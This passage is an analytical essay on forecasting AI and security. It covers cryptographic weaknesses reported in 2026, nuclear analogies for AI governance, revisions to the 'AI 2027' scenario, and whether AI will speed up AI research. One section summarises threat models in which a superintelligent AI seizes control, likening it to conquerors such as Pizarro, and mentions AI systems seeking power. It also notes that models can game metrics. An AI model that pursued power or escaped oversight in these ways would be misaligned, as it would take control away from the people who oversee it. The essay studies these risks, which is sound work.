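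By AI Impacts' measure, the 2026 records are not a large jump. From December 2009 to February 2020 the record rose from 768 to 829 bits, or about six bits a year. At that pace it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026, so Lu's 862 bits was close to the trend, and Weis's 896 was between four and five years ahead of it. The surprise was how quickly the record rose from 862 to 896 bits, which took 16 days instead of the more than five years it would have taken at the old pace.

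A forecaster who knew the formula could have worked out what a given saving would achieve, but not when someone would make the effort. The forecaster could also have used the formula to decide where to look next. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

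### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The formula holds only until someone finds a better method, and AI systems had begun to produce new theory as well. In July 2026, Anthropic reported improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither finding affected any system in use.

By late November there were rumours of something much bigger, and many people came to believe that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces this belief to a computer scientist's comment and a few social media posts, one of them by Elon Musk. A paper that Anthropic released on 30 November turned out not to concern RSA, but this did not mean that the laboratories had found nothing.

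On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

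Days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this, and that the companies appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing.

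The statement does not say which methods are weak. The most likely candidates are the older public-key methods, including RSA, because the statement urges everyone to move to the new standards that replace them. Outsiders can't check this, but they can ask how likely the companies' behaviour would be if the findings were minor. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had a motive to look capable. But they also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and brings little publicity. Fear of quantum computers might explain some of that haste, but probably not such a sudden change of plan at two rival companies.

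### What a test can settle

When Lu first announced his result, he gave almost no details, and Scientific American reported his claim, perhaps a joke, that he had used only pencil and paper. Anyone could still check the result by multiplying the two factors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives factors ending in 919 and 489. Their product must end in the same three digits as 919 × 489 = 449,391, and the challenge number does end in 391. A computer can check all 270 digits in an instant.

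Other results take more work to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it succeeds. The AES result only speeds up a theoretical attack, so it needs a proof, and experts have to check that the proof is about the right claim. Both results can be checked by a definite procedure, but there is none for settling the dispute over a digital Pearl Harbor, which has gone on for 30 years.

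Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, attributes the difference to what analysts can test. They can test an engineered mechanism, such as a piece of software, directly in the environment that concerns them. But many attacks also depend on people, such as whether an employee clicks on a link. A study at one organisation may not hold at another, and people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Whether a city stays calm during a long blackout also depends on how people behave, and nobody can test it by experiment.

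Code-breaking also raises such questions once a weakness is known. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that broke DES, then an American encryption standard, in 56 hours, but the government did not withdraw the standard until 2005. In 2005 researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data is unaltered, and the United States plans to finish retiring it by the end of 2030. These cases suggest that replacing a weak standard takes many years, although neither involved a public warning as urgent as the one in December 2026.

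The mathematician Michele Mosca combines the two kinds of evidence in one rule. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will be exposed if

$$x + y > z$$

Mathematical tests provide evidence about $z$, the time until the encryption is broken, but estimates of $y$, the time needed to replace it, have to come from precedent. If medical records must stay private for ten years and replacement takes seven, as it did for DES, the old encryption has to last another 17 years. OpenAI and Anthropic intend to finish replacing theirs within about seven months, which would make $y$ very small for them. But an adversary may already have copied messages sent under the old encryption, and replacing it now will not protect those messages.

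## Historical precedents and written scenarios in forecasts about AI

Tests of unreleased AI models revealed the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, and nobody has a formula for predicting what later models will be able to do. Forecasters instead argue from earlier technologies, most often nuclear weapons, or write scenarios. In 2026 some also began to argue from a much closer precedent, AI's sudden success in mathematics.

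### The nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web, kept works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|
| Early development and control | The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason. |
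| International security | Rival states may hold back from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if each can sabotage the other's data centres. |
| International institutions | Inspectors may find it easier to keep track of AI chips than of software, much as they keep track of uranium. |
| Domestic safety rules | Developers should have to show that a risk is below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants do. |

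Hatz argues that several common uses of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons do not require a close resemblance, in reply to the many critics who say the two are too different to compare. Nuclear history can provide concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what may fail, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, and this precedent makes it easier to discuss a similar proposal for AI.

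This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but it is not enough for a forecast. The idea of mutual sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", helps an analyst identify questions, such as whether a state could damage a rival's data centres in time, but not answer them. Bohr's proposal is a precedent for asking leaders to consider international control, but they did not adopt it, so it gives little reason to expect leaders to adopt such control for AI.

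The warnings come closest to forecasts. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that states will reject any agreement that favours the leader, but this lesson applies mainly to a rival that expects to catch up, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also favoured the countries that already had the bomb and nearly every other country joined it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

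The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more definite forecast from the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, so Ord expects key ideas to leak from the leading AI developer too, leaving it little time to work on safety before rivals catch up. Chinese models have so far trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average, which is consistent with his forecast but does not show that leaks are the cause, because rivals can also read published research or make the same discoveries themselves.

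Hatz notes that there has been only one nuclear age, and we can't see how it might have gone otherwise. The review also left out works that made no recommendations, so it probably misses some writers who studied the analogy and found nothing to use. It shows how people use the analogy, but doesn't measure how often their conclusions are right.

Whether a difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters depends on the forecast. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that only AI has, such as its resemblance to human intelligence. Most have little bearing on the forecast that controlling chips will limit who has advanced AI, as controlling uranium limited who had the bomb. The exception is that anyone can copy a trained model, unlike a bomb, once its developer releases it openly, as some developers do. The analogy therefore supports forecasts about who can train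 an advanced model better than forecasts about who can use one.

The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares several precedents for governing AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, rules like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a model and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

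Choosing a precedent for each AI system is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles as a whole, but the choice depends on facts that experts dispute. The right precedent may also change quickly. If the cost of training a model to a given standard falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.6 million in three years. A system that fits the nuclear precedent now could soon fit the genetic engineering precedent.

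### Does advanced AI have a precedent?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor infer from earlier technologies that AI will change society slowly. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Their "normal" technologies also include electricity and the internet, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant.

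The best argument for expecting AI to be adopted slowly is that people have to reorganise their work before they get the full benefit of a new technology. When factories first adopted electricity, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Hospitals and banks, which have to follow strict rules, will probably also take years to hand important decisions to AI.

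But a technological security shock can happen before hospitals and banks adopt AI. Researchers at just two companies found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. AI companies also adopt their own products very quickly. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic reported its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The slow spread of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly these companies will adopt AI, though it is a reasonable guide for the wider economy.

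In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), the economist James Miller uses history to argue that superintelligence could be catastrophic. He describes thirteen ways it could go wrong and matches each to past cases. To show how a more capable agent can take control, he cites Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men, and the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India. To show why AI systems with different goals might all seek power, he cites revolutionaries with different aims who all seized the police, the courts and the newspapers.

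These cases are strong evidence that such outcomes are possible, since they happened without any superhuman intelligence. They do not show how likely the outcomes are, because Miller looked for cases where the pattern had occurred. A base rate would have to include failed attempts as well. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors reached Mexico. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896, during the European conquest of Africa. Miller could answer that superintelligence would have a much larger advantage than any conqueror had, but that claim about AI needs its own evidence.

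Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI differs from every precedent. In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?* they list ten contrasts with nuclear weapons. Bombs do not make plans, copy themselves or improve themselves. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and world leaders agree that nuclear war would be a disaster. If a nuclear power plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will get only one chance with superintelligence.

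The contrast about engineering is true of nuclear weapons today but was less true in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of more than 70. Physicists could correct that error by measuring one number. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is no comparable measurement for AI, because nobody has a good way to tell whether a method for making superintelligence safe will work. Their argument is a better reason for concern than the number of contrasts.

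Critics reply that people have often said "this time is different" and have usually been wrong. They add that no evidence can count against the claim, because its supporters can answer any reassuring precedent by imagining a system so intelligent that the precedent would not apply. The warning is sensible, but the claim is occasionally right, as it was about the atomic bomb. The physicists who expected the bomb could name the reaction it depended on, and laboratories could test for that reaction. Anyone who claims that AI is an exception should likewise describe a mechanism and name an observation that would count against the claim. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the nuclear analogy, but they do not show that AI will escape human control.

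### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, AI agents become useful in 2025 and take over coding in 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives before the end of that year, while the United States and China race each other. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity.

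The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the year the AI 2027 team considered most likely for automated coding, and quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. The team did not mean that 2027 was more likely than not. The most likely year can have a probability of only 20 percent. The whole story is even less likely, although readers prone to the conjunction fallacy may think otherwise.

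"AI 2027" contains more checkable numbers than most scenarios. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the predicted measures was about 65 percent of the expected pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75 percent. The best score on a test of software repair was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Counting each prediction separately gives a median pace of 84 percent, so the overall figure depends on the averaging method.

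The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results so that others could check them. None of these results tests the scenario's most important claim, that AI will rapidly improve itself after it takes over coding. Strong revenue growth in 2025 would be likely whether or not that happens, so it should hardly change the claim's probability.

The forecast dates have since moved later and then earlier. The table uses three milestones, in order. The first is automated coding, when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is superintelligence.

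| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario puts all three milestones in 2027. |
| December 2025 | The group's model puts automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding is late 2029. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028. |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. |
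| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the change in April. Some came from new measurements by METR of time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half. But he also reduced the horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by

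$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

This is more than a third of the total shift of about a year and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

The November revision relied mainly on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of less than 4 percent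 to a speed-up that large.

Such a surprise suggests that the model was wrong or the estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They could not establish why the model had failed, so the remaining futures may match the present for the wrong reasons. METR's range is also wide. If total progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution was a factor of about 1.24, which would have been much less surprising.

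Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. He thought many people were only catching up with what AI companies had already reported about their progress.

Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, because new evidence should change it. But probability theory gives a way to check whether someone changes it too much. If a forecaster's probabilities $p$ are sound, the squares of the changes should on average add up to the fall in $p(1-p)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty:

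$$E\left[\sum (\Delta p)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\left[p_n(1-p_n)\right]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 30 to 15 to 60 percent. The squared changes add up to 0.225, but the uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. This can happen once by chance, but a forecaster who does it on many questions is probably overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project's record on its main questions is too short for this test. The return to 2027 is a revised forecast, not an outcome, so it does not confirm the original scenario.

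### Planning with scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found a similar problem throughout the forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The field has no resolved forecasts against which to check its probabilities. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In an expert survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

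Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably strengthens it only a little, because the forecasters all watch the same AI releases and can read each other's work. Their estimates, like those of the interwar writers on air raids, are therefore not independent.

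They mainly advise using forecasts to construct scenarios rather than to settle on a date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments could also choose in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent measures something slightly different, but it suggests that this trigger may not be far off. The advice works well for cheap preparations, but governments need at least rough probabilities to choose between expensive ones and preparations for many other plausible disasters.

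A scenario can also mislead by leaving out how people respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two scenarios for this. In both, AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and politics, social feedback only makes matters worse, and nobody resists effectively. Jedlička expects people to organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, and thinks "AI 2027" may be closer to reality because it includes a conflict between the United States and China.

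The objection is convincing, but it does not show which responses would succeed. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. A forecaster can still use the point by checking what a forecast assumes about people's reactions. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The chance that people will act belongs in the forecast, as with Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. If, for example, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, a 30 percent chance of a slowdown lowers the overall figure to 45 percent, even with the same assumptions about the technology.

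### From mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used AI's recent progress in mathematics as a precedent for AI research. AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to speed up just as suddenly. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

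The argument is stronger than most historical analogies because Patel names causes that mathematics and AI research share. In both fields, a computer can check many results, so models can practise and learn from the outcome. A proof checker can confirm a proof, and developers can measure a new model's pretraining loss. Both fields also reward persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring areas. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. One AI researcher told him that people could have invented it two years earlier with existing knowledge.

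The success has already spread to at least one other field. In the blog post *The short age of dragon riders*, the physicist Tilloy (2026) reports that since about August the public models have been better than most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks. But Tilloy finds that they still lack research taste, and that the best physicists are better at choosing questions and finding a way out of a dead end. Similarly, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields in mathematics.

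Patel answers that this matters less in AI research because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. The distinction is reasonable, but companies still have to decide which expensive experiments to run, and poor taste in choosing them would waste their chips.

Another objection is that progress in AI is harder to measure than it looks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to Cindy Wu, who says that most of the work is finding measures that models cannot game. He replies that there are many general measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. A study he helped pay for found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and artificially generated text, both of which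 AI could take over. But no single measure is enough, since most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3 did not show up in loss alone.

Experiments may make the biggest difference between the fields. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing an idea about AI can require a long training run on many chips. If a share $f$ of research time goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

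$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

If researchers spend half their time waiting, even instant thinking would only double the pace of research. If they spend a tenth of it waiting and AI makes the rest 100 times faster, the pace rises about ninefold. The fraction of time spent waiting, $f$, is often close to zero in pure mathematics. AI could also lower $f$ in AI research by choosing better experiments or running them on smaller models, so today's fraction does not set a permanent limit.

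Patel has drawn conclusions from mathematics before. About three years ago he suggested to Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, that an AI able to win Olympiad gold would be AGI. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from June 2026, Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right to expect Olympiad gold to be just another benchmark. The inference of November 2026 is safer because it extends the lesson only to one similar field, not to all human work. In *Terence Tao*, from March 2026, Patel also used the history of astronomy to argue that confirming a correct idea can take decades. Copernicus's theory of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it replaced. A good new design for AI might also do worse than existing ones in early tests.

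METR's report is also direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so that claim no longer depends on the analogy. The analogy matters more for the prediction of a sudden further jump, but it can't tell us how long the acceleration would last. A proof does not usually improve the AI that found it. AI research can produce a better AI, which then does more research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes $q$ times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take

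$$6 \times \frac{1-q^{10}}{1-q} \text{ months}$$

With $q = 0.8$ this is about 27 months, and with $q = 1.1$ it is about eight years. AI's success in mathematics is consistent with either value.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback will be strong enough. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software, running on a fixed supply of chips, will set off such an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is over 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

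To move Erdil to even odds, new evidence would have to be four to nine times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it is not. One measurement of how much faster Anthropic is working cannot be that strong, because the pace could double whether $q$ is above or below 1. A series of measurements could provide stronger evidence, especially if it distinguished gains due to better software from those due to additional chips.
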